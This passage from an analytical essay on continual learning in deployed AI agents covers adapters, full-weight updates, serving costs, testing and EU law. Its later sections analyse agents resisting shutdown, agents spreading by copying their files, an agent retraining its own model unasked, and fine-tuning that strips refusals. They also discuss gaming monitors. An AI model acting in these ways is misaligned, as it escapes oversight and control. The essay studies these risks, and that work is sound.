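But pooling feedback can also leave out the local skills that Patel had in mind. Suppose one company wants a comment above every function and another wants none. Their feedback pulls the shared weights in opposite directions, and the model can satisfy both only if it learns to tell from the context which company it is working for. Notes can often supply that context. If they can't, a shared model will learn only what its users have in common.

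### Where separate lineages could begin

Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations or kinds of work. SiliconANGLE reports that Thomson Reuters is open to letting customers adapt Thomson to their own knowledge and is discussing direct access to the model with large law firms. Speaking to Sequoia Capital, the founders of Engram argued for this kind of tailoring because many companies have their own tools and ways of working, which the leading models never see in training.

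If two law firms each trained all of Thomson's weights on their own files, they would create separate lineages, or lines of models that start from the same weights but no longer share updates. The difference between the two firms' models would have no useful rank limit, but the copies inside each firm could remain identical. If 500 firms each ran 1,000 identical copies, there would be 500 different models instead of 500,000. Models would differ only between organisations, which is far less divergence than if every worker had the personal model people often imagine.

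A firm could put an adapter on the shared model instead of using full training. With rank-r adapters, any two firms' models would differ by at most rank 2r in each matrix. Cursor hasn't said which method it would use. An adapter seems the natural place to start, because one firm produces little feedback and reinforcement learning needs little capacity. A firm with a huge private archive has a stronger case for full training, as Thomson Reuters did.

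A separately trained version of a model also doesn't get later improvements to the shared one. If Cursor released a better shared checkpoint a few hours after a customer had trained its own version, the customer would have to do without the improvement or repeat its training. The same problem arises on a larger scale whenever a company adopts a new base model.

### Moving what an agent has learned to a new base

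Such changes are common. Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, writes that Thomson Reuters has changed Thomson's base model "many times" and will keep doing so as open models improve. C3 AI has repeated its training over five generations. Written notes can move to a new base model unchanged, but an adapter usually can't.

A new base model's matrices may have different shapes from the old one's, and an adapter for a matrix with 4,096 columns can't be added to one with 5,120. Even when the shapes match, the same position may represent different things in the two models. Suppose one layer of the old model represents formality in position 1 and length in position 2, and later layers use them in that order. A new model could use the opposite order throughout and behave identically. An adapter that increases the number in position 1 would then make the old model's output more formal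 and the new model's output longer.

The old adapter has a better chance of working fairly well if the new base was made by training the old one further, because the positions have probably kept most of their meaning. But the adapter was fitted to correct the old model's errors, and if the further training has already corrected them, the adapter will apply the same correction again.

One approach is to translate the adapter. A developer runs the same texts through both models and looks for a matrix M_in that converts the old inputs of a layer into the new ones, and a matrix M_out that does the same for its outputs. The translated change is

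Δ_new = M_out Δ_old M_in⁺

where M_in⁺ approximately reverses M_in. Its rank can't exceed that of the old adapter, so the bound survives the move. But two different models may not have layers that correspond this neatly, and a poor match would lose part of the skill. The old adapter may then still serve as a starting point for further training, as in *GRAFT*.

Another approach is to have the old model answer a set of questions with its adapter attached, then train a new adapter for the new model to imitate those answers. This works even if the two models are completely different internally, but the new adapter also copies the old one's mistakes and learns nothing about questions left out of the set.

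The most direct way is to keep the original experience and train on it again. An agent that records 20,000 tokens a day accumulates 7.3 million in a year. By the standard estimate, training takes 6 operations per weight per token, so one pass over those tokens with an 8-billion-weight model takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A B200, the chip used to train Thomson, would need about nine minutes at 30% of its peak speed. A million such agents would need about 144,000 GPU-hours, more than Thomson's entire training run.

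Skills learned from scores are harder to retrain, because the stored attempts came from the old model and the user isn't there to score new ones. The developer could train on the successful attempts as worked examples, but this off-policy training tends to cause more forgetting unless the settings are gentle. Customers may also refuse to let a company keep their data for years, which makes it hard to recover what the old adapter learned from them.

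### Does a new base bring the copies back together?

If every copy starts on the new base with a fresh rank-16 adapter, the difference between any two copies again has rank at most 32 per matrix, no matter how many adapters they merged before. Regularly replacing the base can therefore limit the effect of merging. If copies merge a rank-16 adapter every night and move to a new base every 60 days, the difference between two of them has rank at most 2 × 16 × 60 = 1,920 before it returns to zero.

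The copies' behaviour may not converge even when their weights do. If each copy retrains on its own stored experience, it may recover the habits that made it different. Replacement also adds drift between versions, since nothing limits how much the new base differs from the old one. Users could therefore notice the biggest change on the day the copies' weights become most alike.

How far the versions drift depends on where each new generation starts. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2. If every generation starts from the same checkpoint and stays within a distance d of it, any two generations are at most 2d apart. If each instead starts from the previous one and moves at most d, n generations can move the weights as far as nd. Chen and colleagues expect later versions of Thomson to build increasingly on earlier ones. They ask whether the gains will compound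 or drift will eventually force a return to a fresh open model.

Switching to a new base model might not remove all of the old model's influence. Chen and colleagues hope to replace the outside models that score Thomson's answers with earlier versions of Thomson. If an earlier version favours a certain kind of answer, its scores could pass that preference on to a successor, even one with a new base.

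### Models that change as they read

In some designs, the weights change while the model is in use, so nobody has to schedule a training run. Test-time training is the simplest example. Part of the model is a small memory matrix W, and each token supplies a cue k and a value v for the memory to associate with it. As the model reads, it takes a training step to reduce the error ‖Wk − v‖²:

W_new = W − 2η(Wk − v)kᵀ

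where η is the step size. With single numbers, W = 0, k = 1, v = 2 and η = 0.25, the first step moves W to 1 and a second step on the same pair moves it to 1.5. The memory gets closer to the right answer, 2, each time it meets the pair.

Each step has rank 1, so n tokens can change the matrix by rank n. Two identical copies that read different texts could differ at full rank in a 4,096-wide memory after 2,048 tokens each, or about three pages. That is far faster than any schedule of merging adapters. But if the software resets the memory after each conversation, the difference lasts no longer than the text in an ordinary model's context. The effect on the divergence bound depends mostly on whether the changes persist.

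Google's Nested Learning aims to make some of them last longer. IBM describes it as treating a network as a set of learning problems that update at different speeds. Fast parts deal with the immediate context, slower parts pick up stable patterns, and the deepest layers stay mostly fixed. Suppose one part updates every 16 tokens and another every million. An agent that reads 20,000 tokens a day would update the first part 1,250 times a day and the second once every 50 days.

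Google built a prototype called Hope on this principle. It predicted text better than a standard transformer and found facts hidden in long documents better than an earlier test-time training model. These tests provide little evidence about whether it could learn a job over several months. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told the company's magazine that the results don't solve forgetting, although spreading updates over several timescales may reduce it. Goodhart also warned that such a model could behave differently for different users, which makes security and consistency harder to ensure.

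Behrouz and Mirrokni's October 2026 method goes further towards lasting change by moving what a model has learned during use into its long-term weights. If a company ran it separately for each user, the copies would no longer share a frozen base. If the company first pooled the lessons across users, the result would be another shared update like Cursor's.

### Oak Lab and Inkling

Richard Sutton, who thinks an agent must constantly update its picture of the world, started Oak Lab in July 2026. The company has revealed little, but it seems to be planning agents with about a trillion weights that learn continually and cheaply, according to Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026). If each agent kept updating its own weights on the job, the agents would no longer share a base model. Oak Lab would then be the strongest challenge to the shared base, but it hasn't shown that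 such agents work or said how many would share what they learn.

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in the same month. It has 975 billion weights, uses 41 billion of them for each token, and can read up to a million tokens at once. The company says Inkling isn't the strongest model available, even among open ones, and offers it as a base for customers to adapt. From the day of release, they could do this through Tinker, the company's training service, which uses LoRA. Because the weights are open, a customer with enough hardware could train all of them instead.

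Other suppliers are preparing for many adapters too. Founder Park reports that Fireworks, which helped Cursor train all of Composer's weights, can also host hundreds of LoRA adapters on one base model and choose among them for each request. Together AI fine-tunes with LoRA by default.

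## What it costs to give each copy its own weights

The argument's fourth premise is that the gain from larger updates exceeds their cost. Cursor and Thomson Reuters found it worth training all the weights of a model that everyone shares. Giving each copy its own full set of weights is much more expensive, because a server can no longer read the weights once for several copies. This is largely why suppliers such as Fireworks and Together AI favour adapters.

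### One reading for many requests

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU (the chip that runs the model) must read the weights from its memory. Reading them takes much longer than the arithmetic for a single token. Servers therefore use batching, in which the GPU reads each weight once and applies it to many users' requests.

Suppose a GPU reads 3.2 terabytes per second and runs a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, or 16 GB. Each step reads all the weights once, which takes 5 milliseconds, so a single request gets 200 tokens per second. A batch of 100 requests shares the same 5-millisecond reading, so the GPU produces 20,000 tokens per second in total. If each request needed its own full model, the GPU would read 1.6 terabytes per step. That would take half a second even if the models fit in its memory, and the total would fall back to 200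 tokens per second.

Small adapters avoid most of this loss. A hundred rank-16 adapters add 8.8 GB to the 16 GB base, so each step takes 7.75 milliseconds and the GPU produces about 12,900 tokens per second. This estimate ignores the memory used by each request's context and some overheads that matter.

Batching requests matters less while a model reads a prompt, because the model can process many of the prompt's tokens at the same time. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) note in *InfiniLoRA* that one request can keep a GPU busy at this stage, whereas keeping it busy while the model writes answers takes tens to hundreds of requests.

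### How servers handle many adapters

*PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026) traces current multi-adapter serving to two systems, Punica and S-LoRA. Punica introduced GPU programs that apply a different adapter to each request in a batch. The server multiplies the whole batch by the shared matrix W, then computes each request's adapter term separately and adds it. S-LoRA keeps most adapters in the server's ordinary memory and moves them to the GPU when a request uses them. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, combines the two approaches.

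Copies can share the base weights W only while their adapters stay separate, since each merged adapter needs its own copy of W. Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *EpiLoRA* that merging can also erase what an adapter has learned. Many servers round the base weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, and a merged change survives this rounding only where it exceeds half the gap between adjacent allowed values.

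Separate adapters slow a server down more than you would expect from their size. On one type of GPU, reading a layer's adapter takes about a microsecond, but the chain of small programs that applies it takes about 13 microseconds. This delay doesn't shrink when the base model runs faster at lower precision, so a single rank-64 adapter added 16% to the response time of an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits, 26% at 8 bits and 43% at 4 bits. Tran and Yu hide most of the delay by running part of the adapter's work while the GPU is still reading the base weights.

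Using more adapters within a batch also slows generation. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the batch at 256 requests and increased the number of different adapters from 8 to 128, which raised the time per token from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds on a model with 3 billion weights. Part of the slowdown came from software that reserved a full batch's worth of work for every adapter. Li and colleagues fixed that and also dropped each adapter partway through the answer, leaving the base model to finish it. Throughput rose by up to 3.02 times, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.9% of its original value. Dropping the adapter early reduced accuracy more on some tasks, including school maths.

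PreFT uses the adapter only while the model reads the prompt. The adapter still influences the answer because the model uses its internal record of the prompt as it writes. With 512 adapters on Llama-3.1-70B, this gave 1.9 times the throughput of ordinary multi-adapter serving. With 32 adapters on the 8-billion-weight Llama, one version of PreFT ran almost as fast as the base model alone and about 1.9 times as fast as ordinary LoRA. Ordinary adapters therefore cut throughput roughly in half in that test, even though they were only rank 1.

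Prompt-only adapters caused only a small loss in quality. On later tests, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues found no statistically significant difference overall after supervised training, and an average drop of about two points after reinforcement learning. With these adapters, all copies write their answers using the same weights and differ only in how they have read the prompt. Pressure to save money could therefore make copies more alike than the divergence bound requires.

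### Memory for a thousand agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which has learned something different. The table compares full copies with rank-16 adapters at two bytes per weight. For the trillion-weight model, each adapter is assumed to be about 1% of the base's size, as in Mind Lab's Macaron-V1.

| | 8 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| One base model | 16 GB | 2 TB |
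| 1,000 full copies | 16 TB | 2,000 TB |
| 1,000 adapters | 88 GB | About 20 TB |
| One base plus 1,000 adapters | 104 GB | About 22 TB |

Adapters cut the memory by a factor of about 154 for the smaller model and 91 for the larger one. The smaller model and all its adapters would fit on two 80 GB GPUs. The larger model's adapters need ten times as much memory as the base model, so the server would have to keep most of them outside GPU memory and load them when needed.

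The larger model's adapters are so big because most models of that size are mixtures of experts, which contain many separate blocks of weights and use only a few for each token. An adapter usually needs a part for every block. Chen and colleagues calculate that a rank-64 adapter takes up 0.70 GB on an ordinary model with 32 billion weights and 6.18 GB on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, so 100 GB of memory could hold 142 adapters for the ordinary model but only 16 for the mixture of experts. They instead ran the adapters on a separate server shared by several copies of the base model, which let the system handle up to 3.05 times as many requests within the same time limits.

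Even on ordinary models, adapters take up memory that could otherwise hold the context of each request. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) reports that vLLM's throughput fell from 77.8 to 45.8 requests per second when the number of adapters in GPU memory doubled from 128 to 256. *LoRAForge* (2026) reports about 1.5 times the throughput from compressing a whole collection of adapters.

### Training costs less than serving

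Thinking Machines calculates that training an adapter takes slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full training for each pass over the data. For a square matrix of width N, full training takes N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² to work out how each weight should change. LoRA replaces the last step with a much smaller calculation for its thin matrices, so for rank R the total is

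2N² + 6NR

instead of 3N². With N = 4,096 and R = 16, the ratio is 67.4%.

The difference in memory is far larger. A common setup for full training uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and the optimizer's running averages. Excluding intermediate results, an 8-billion-weight model therefore needs 128 GB for full training, compared with about 17 GB for training a rank-16 adapter on a frozen base. Thinking Machines estimates that full training usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as running the same model.

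RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a reinforcement learning system, gives a similar ratio for a much larger model. Each running copy of the 744-billion-weight GLM-5.2 used four GPUs, but training used 32, and even then the optimizer's data had to go to disk. RadixArk at first trained only adapters for two even larger models, Kimi K3 and a 2.4-trillion-weight version of Qwen3.8, because full training would not fit on its cluster.

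Miles can also train several adapters at once on one copy of the base. Each adapter has its own data, reward and optimizer, and a training batch can mix examples for different adapters. After each training step, Miles sends the servers only the adapters that changed. This feature is still experimental, and RadixArk gives no speed measurements for it. *DeltaServe* (2026) describes a related design that trains adapters inside the program that answers users' requests.

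But agents can share the machines used for full training. By the earlier estimate, a B200 GPU can train an 8-billion-weight model on a year of one agent's transcripts in about nine minutes, so a day's transcripts would take about a second and a half. A small training cluster could train a thousand agents in turn in less than half an hour, plus the time to load and save each one's 128 GB. Reinforcement learning would take longer because the model must generate many attempts. Still, for agents that learn from modest amounts of text, the bigger expense is serving the separate models all day.

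### Testing, undoing and deleting

Each set of weights that changes separately also needs separate tests. If a test suite takes one GPU-hour and 1,000 agents update every night, testing takes 1,000 GPU-hours a day, or about 42 GPUs running continuously. Ten GPUs could serve all 1,000 agents, at 100 agents per GPU. Testing one shared update a day would take only one GPU-hour. Adapters don't reduce the amount of testing needed, since even a rank-1 adapter can change a model's behaviour broadly. The need for testing therefore favours shared updates or written notes, but does little to favour adapters over full weights.

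Adapters reduce the storage needed to be able to undo an update. Keeping 30 daily versions of an 8-billion-weight model takes 480 GB per agent, compared with 2.6 GB for rank-16 adapters. The post *angles of attack for continual learning safety* lists the ability to roll back an update as one of two properties that matter most for the risk from agents that keep learning. The other is people's ability to read what the agent has stored, which neither adapters nor full weights allow.

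Giving each customer separate weights helps privacy, because one customer's data can't leak to another through a shared model. But it's harder to remove a single document from weights than from notes. If a client asks a law firm to delete a file, the firm can delete an agent's note about it in seconds. If the agent has trained on the file, the firm would have to restore weights from before that training and redo all the later training. Adapters have the same problem, though retraining them takes less compute.

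Copies with different weights also can't reuse each other's computation on a common prompt. If 1,000 agents start with the same company manual, a server with shared weights can process it once and keep the result for all of them. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues note that their adapters prevent this.

### Does learning in weights have to use adapters?

People in online forums have argued that continual learning through weights has to use LoRA, because full-weight updates for each user would stop companies from batching different users' requests. They add that a company must save the data used to train each adapter, or the agent will lose what it has learned when the base model changes. On this view, the first methods that companies call continual learning will train perhaps 1% as many weights as the model contains, or fewer.

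One participant gave a 40% chance that the solution would be closer to small weight updates, 30% that it would be closer to database queries, and 30% that the question would stay unresolved. None of the options covered large updates to each copy.

The argument is convincing for a service with many users who each send a few requests at a time. It doesn't apply to shared updates like Cursor's. It also weakens if developers can compress the differences between full models, or if one customer has enough requests to fill a batch.

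### Compressing a full-weight update to one bit

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *BitDelta* that a full-weight update can take far less memory than a full model. Their method subtracts the base weights from the trained weights and keeps only the sign of each difference, which takes one bit. It then multiplies all the signs in a matrix by one number, initially the average size of the differences. If four weights changed by 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.4, the average size is 0.25, and the compressed changes are 0.25, −0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. A short round of training then adjusts this number for each matrix so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the uncompressed trained model as closely as possible.

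This reduced a 13.48 GB update to Llama-2-7B to 1.24 GB, and a 137.95 GB update to the 70-billion-weight version to 8.95 GB. The compressed 7-billion-weight chat model scored 20.2% on school maths, compared with 22.7% for the uncompressed one. When Liu and colleagues instead approximated the same update with matrices of rank 128, which take up as much memory as the one-bit version, the score fell to 11.8%. (An adapter trained at rank 128 from the start might do better than this approximation.)

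A matrix of plus and minus signs can have full rank, so two copies with one-bit updates can differ in every direction. A company could therefore remove the limit on rank and still have all copies share one base model. With 16 or more different models in a batch, BitDelta answered each user over ten times faster than separate full models would, though slightly slower than S-LoRA with rank-128 adapters.

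*D-QRELO* (2026), a later compression method, gives the total storage for K models as

(1 + ρK) × M

where M is the size of the base and ρ is the compressed size of an update as a fraction of M. With 1,000 agents, a 16 GB base and BitDelta's ratio of about 1/11, this comes to roughly 1.5 TB. That is about a tenth of the memory for full copies, but 14 times as much as one base with rank-16 adapters. For a matrix 4,096 wide, an adapter above rank 128 takes up more space than a one-bit full-weight update. A company whose adapters keep growing may therefore find it cheaper to switch to full-weight updates, unless it compresses the adapters as well.

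Compression has been improving, and some later work is aimed at the kind of use that on-the-job learning would require. *DeltaZip* (2023) can serve adapters and compressed full-weight updates in parallel on the same base. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov, 2025) uses a separate scale for each row or column to preserve more detail.

It is less certain that these methods would preserve what an agent learns at work. *Delta-CoMe* (2024) points out that the BitDelta tests covered only chat models, and recommends giving more bits to the most important parts of an update. The changes from one day's learning might also be too small to survive compression that gives every change in a matrix the same magnitude. The company would probably have to keep the exact weights on disk for further training and compress a new copy for the server after each round.

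### Customers who can fill a server

A large customer may not need compression. If a firm has 100 agents working at once on the same weights, their requests can form a full batch, so the firm loses little by having its own model. The same could apply to a single user who runs many agents on one problem and gives them all each update together.

Some individual agents might also be worth a dedicated machine. In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the blogger Gwern proposes models that train continually on one person's corrections and preferences, arguing that an hour spent correcting a frozen model is wasted. Gwern has founded a start-up to build these models and expects the first customers to be people such as chief executives and researchers. For these users, a small improvement could justify a large bill, but the essay doesn't measure the improvement.

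Some rough prices show how large that bill might be. Suppose an 8-billion-weight model runs on one GPU at $3 an hour. RadixArk's figure of four GPUs for a 744-billion-weight model, stored at one byte per weight, suggests about six for a trillion weights. Assume that these cost $5 an hour each, and that either server can handle 100 requests at once. The yearly cost per agent, with the server running all the time, is then:

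| Agents sharing the same weights | 8 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $26,000 | $263,000 |
| 10 | $2,600 | $26,000 |
| 100 | $260 | $2,600 |

An agent that works only 2,000 hours a year could cost less than a quarter as much as one that runs full-time, if other models used the machines the rest of the time. A dedicated trillion-weight model would then cost about $60,000 a year and a dedicated 8-billion-weight one about $6,000. RadixArk sent new weights for the trillion-weight Kimi K2 to 32 machines in about seven seconds, so swapping models needn't take long. One-bit compression might cut the full-time cost of the trillion-weight model to around $20,000 a year if it works at that scale, but Liu and colleagues tested it only up to 70 billion weights.

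On these assumptions, a separate full set of weights becomes affordable for most work when somewhere between ten and a hundred agents, the scale of a department or a company, use it at once. The threshold could be higher for a mixture-of-experts model, because each block of weights processes only some of the tokens and so needs a larger batch to run efficiently.

Cheaper hardware would lower every figure in the table, so more individual agents would be worth a model of their own. But the cost ratio between separate and shared weights would stay the same, and companies may prefer to spend the savings on a better shared model. At these prices, a dedicated 8-billion-weight model costs ten times as much as a hundredth share of a trillion-weight model. To be worth buying, the dedicated model would have to learn enough on the job to outperform a far more capable model that has notes and a small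 adapter. That seems unlikely for most individual agents, so the fourth premise is much stronger for shared models and large customers than for a separate model per agent.

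## What a weaker bound would change

If some deployed agents outgrow small adapters, the consequences depend on what people relied on the divergence bound for. Testers want a copy to stay close to the model they tested, and developers hope its safety training will last. Companies need copies to be interchangeable, and regulators have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one.

### Testing a model that keeps learning

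Before release, developers can test a model in thousands of automated scenarios, and the results are useful because users will get the same model. After six months in a job, an agent also has a large store of lessons that a test of the base model leaves out. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that testers will find this store hard to imitate. They could generate an artificial memory of the same size, but in a real one each event leads to others. A mistake in March might lead to a complaint, then a new rule, and then an odd habit in June.

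The post distinguishes updates in three ways, each a matter of degree. Updates are bounded if the agent can drift only so far from the version developers tested, and unbounded if it can drift any distance. They are legible if people can read what the agent has learned, and inscrutable if they can't. They can also be individual to one copy or shared by many. The table applies these distinctions to the main ways of learning on the job.

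| Way of learning | Drift from the tested model | Can people read the lessons? | Who gets them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes kept by one agent | Deleting the notes restores the tested model | Yes | One agent |
| Notes shared by a team | Deleting the notes restores the tested model | Yes | Every agent that reads them |
| One small adapter per copy, with a size cap | Bounded in rank and size | No | One copy |
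| Adapters merged repeatedly in each copy | Unbounded, unless the developer limits the total change | No | One copy |
| Full-weight updates to a shared model | Unbounded, unless the developer limits the total change | No | Everyone |

According to the post, unbounded and inscrutable updates are by far the most dangerous, especially if many copies share them, because bad habits could then spread between copies unnoticed. However, a shared update takes less effort to test.

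Even a bounded change in weights doesn't guarantee that test results still hold, since a rank-1 adapter can change conduct broadly. A limit on outputs is more useful. Suppose the base model misbehaves in a fraction p of its answers, and the KL divergence of a copy's answers from the base's, measured over whole answers to the same inputs, is at most D. The copy's rate of misbehaviour, q, must then satisfy

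q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

If the base misbehaves in 0.1% of its answers and D is 0.02, the copy can misbehave in at most about 1.2%. If D is 1, the limit rises to about 22%. The guarantee covers only the kinds of input the testers used, and an agent's own notes are part of its input.

A later post in the sequence, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, suggests a way to use such a limit. The company keeps the version it tested before release and switches to it whenever the learning agent's output diverges too far from what the tested version would have produced. Running both models on every task might cost too much. The post also recommends readable lessons, reversible updates, and training the model's character so that later learning can't easily override it. It also recommends tests that follow an agent's behaviour over time instead of examining a single snapshot.

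Another remedy is to hold back each weight update until a monitor has approved the output it is based on. The agent mustn't learn from the monitor's scores, or it would in effect be training to get past the monitor. Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's original training data, but an agent that keeps learning could pick it up later, a piece at a time. Filtering what the agent has learned is easier if it stores its lessons as readable text.

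The sequence favours agents that learn mainly through text and says they could plausibly do most white-collar jobs, but it warns that agents with unbounded weight updates might outcompete them. Developers of open models will probably release such agents anyway, and if these are much more capable, other companies may feel they have to follow. The pressure would be strongest in research, where an agent may have to build on many new and interdependent ideas. Companies might then use the unbounded agents internally and sell tested snapshots of them, so the hardest agents to test would be working inside the AI companies.

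The published results so far suggest only moderate pressure to update model weights. Cursor's gains from real-time training were a few per cent, and C3 AI's agents with frozen weights came fairly close to its specially trained model, though they were much slower. Developers also have a reason to keep using text, because they are already building tools around readable notes and would have to rebuild them if they switched.

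Most of these remedies assume that the company controls when its model changes. But Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes experiments in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained the model it ran on without being told to.

### Whether safety training survives

Assistants refuse some requests because their developers trained them to. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that this training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a model that can forget old skills can also forget to refuse. An adapter leaves those weights unchanged, but the model's behaviour depends on both the base and the adapter, and the adapter can override what the base has learned.

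This can happen even when the new training data are harmless. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), several studies have found that ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards, perhaps because safety training is brittle. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers trained LoRA adapters for two models, with 2 billion and 8 billion weights, on school maths problems. Both models became substantially less safe, though not as unsafe as after training on harmful material. The paper's method, designed to protect refusals during training, prevented much of the damage while keeping maths scores competitive.

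But harmless training doesn't always have this effect. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless training raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 95% with an ordinary LoRA adapter, and to 99% with SaLoRA, an adapter designed to preserve safety. When 5% of the training examples were openly harmful, refusal rates across a Llama and a Qwen model fell to 4–6% with ordinary LoRA and 12–16% with SaLoRA. For an agent that learns on the job, the content of its training data may therefore matter more than the choice of adapter.

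Small adapters don't seem to preserve a model's safety training better than full fine-tuning does. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), a study of deliberate attacks, training adapters removed more of a model's safety training than full fine-tuning did. The advantage of an adapter is that the company can remove it to restore the original model, including its refusals. A company that trains the full weights can do this only if it has kept a copy of the original.

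Adapters can also hold safety training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that a LoRA "patch" made models safer with almost no loss of general ability, whereas full training on only the same kind of safety examples reduced that ability more. A company could add one such patch, S, to every copy without making the copies differ more, because S cancels out of the difference just as W does. But the company would have trained S on the base model, and a copy's own adapter might counteract it, so each combination would still need testing.

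Safety training also covers more than refusals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares learning agents to people whose jobs reward bad habits, such as staff who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. An agent that learns from sales figures might become manipulative without seeing a harmful example. A test that counts refusals would miss this, and most of the available evidence is about refusals. The post suggests that companies could repeat some character training before redeploying each updated model, perhaps every day. This would be easy to add to a shared cycle like Cursor's but expensive to repeat for thousands of separate models.

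### Replacing one copy with another

Shared weights might make agents easier to shut down. Suppose an agent cares about finishing a project. If a company shuts the agent down and an identical copy takes over, the project still gets finished, so the agent has little reason to resist. This argument becomes less convincing as the agent learns things that its replacement doesn't know.

Let U be the value of the agent's continued work, judged by its own goals, and v the value of what a replacement without its lessons would do. If b is the chance that somebody restores those lessons from a backup, the agent's expected loss from replacement is

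(1 − b)(U − v)

Suppose U is 100 and v is 70. An agent that keeps everything it has learned in notes or a 90-megabyte adapter is easy to back up. If b is 0.99, its expected loss is 0.3. An agent whose learning is spread through its trillion weights, with no backup, has an expected loss of 30.

A company can save full weights too. With the same 99% chance of restoration, the second agent would also expect to lose only 0.3. The risk depends on whether a backup exists and whether anybody will use it. Size affects this indirectly, because full weights take up far more storage, so a company might save them less often or not at all. The company might also have moved to a new base model by the time it restores the agent, and the new model could read the old notes but not use the old weights.

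A further reply is that differences in goals matter more than differences in weights. A new copy with the same goals can relearn the job, but one with different goals may use equal skill for something the agent doesn't value, which could bring v down to zero. Backups don't help, because a company that shuts down an agent for having bad goals won't restore it. With b and v both at zero, the agent expects to lose all 100. The argument from replaceability is therefore least reassuring when a company most needs the shutdown to work.

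The divergence bound doesn't help here, because we can infer little from it about goals, which could change even if the weights didn't. The LessWrong post gives the example of an agent that starts out trying to be helpful, harmless and honest, notices that these aims conflict, and puts one above the others. An agent with a lasting memory could save that conclusion and act on it from then on.

The argument also depends on the agent caring about the result, not about producing it personally, and it covers only replacement by a similar copy. If a developer withdraws a model altogether, none of its copies can take over, so copies with the same goals would all have the same reason to object. In the post's scenario, companies regularly release new snapshots as drop-in replacements for old ones. A new snapshot might do the customer's work well and still have goals that the old version would oppose,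 so drift between versions matters as well as divergence between copies.

Keeping everything an agent has learned in a small file makes the agent easy to restore, but it also makes it easier for the agent to spread. The post describes a scenario in which agents copy the files that define their personality and start new agents from them. An agent with access to a suitable model elsewhere could do this without stealing any weights. Two terabytes of unique weights would be much harder to move unnoticed.

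### When a changed model counts as new in European law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, which is usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything that company does to the model after its main training run starts as development of the same model. A developer could therefore update its own model every five hours for years without legally creating a new one. It would have to keep the documentation up to date and, for the most powerful models, keep assessing what the Act calls systemic risk.

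The rules are different when another company modifies the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. A company that crosses the threshold must document its changes and new training data, and for a model with systemic risk it must also assess and reduce the risks.

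In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

A single agent's learning would not come close to the threshold in any realistic period. For full training of the same model, computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a model trained on 9 trillion tokens would need another 3 trillion to reach the threshold. An agent that trained on 20,000 tokens a day would take about 410,000 years. A million such agents contributing to one shared model would take about five months.

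However, this assumes that the updates count together. Each day's pooled training would use 20 billion tokens, less than 1% of the threshold. The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines don't settle whether a series of small modifications should be added together, and advises companies to keep a running total. When a developer merges weights, the Commission includes the computation that produced them in the model's cumulative total. This suggests that updates should be added together, but that part of the guidelines isn't about the one-third test.

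It may also be unclear who is modifying the model when a customer's agent learns on the developer's servers. The Commission decides case by case, partly based on who controls the weights. If a modification falls below the threshold, Orrick thinks responsibility probably stays with the original provider, which may not know what its customers have changed. The firm therefore recommends contracts that require customers to report their modifications.

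Computation is a poor measure of how much a model's conduct has changed. Changing the political values of Thomson's base model took very little computation, and a rank-1 adapter that causes broad misbehaviour can take even less. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining the compute threshold with a check on whether a modification creates or increases risks. They also propose that the original developer test the base model and the modifier test its version in the setting where people will use it. If the base model is still available, investigators can run both to see which one is responsible for a harmful answer.

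The Act's separate test for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment, doesn't depend on computation. A company can become the provider of such a system by making a change that the original assessment didn't cover, if the change affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Hacker and Holweg think fine-tuning can qualify if it significantly changes the system's behaviour or risks, so even one small adapter could be enough. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the obligations for these uses apply from 2 December 2027. A company that wants its recruitment agent to learn on the job may therefore need to have the planned learning assessed in advance.
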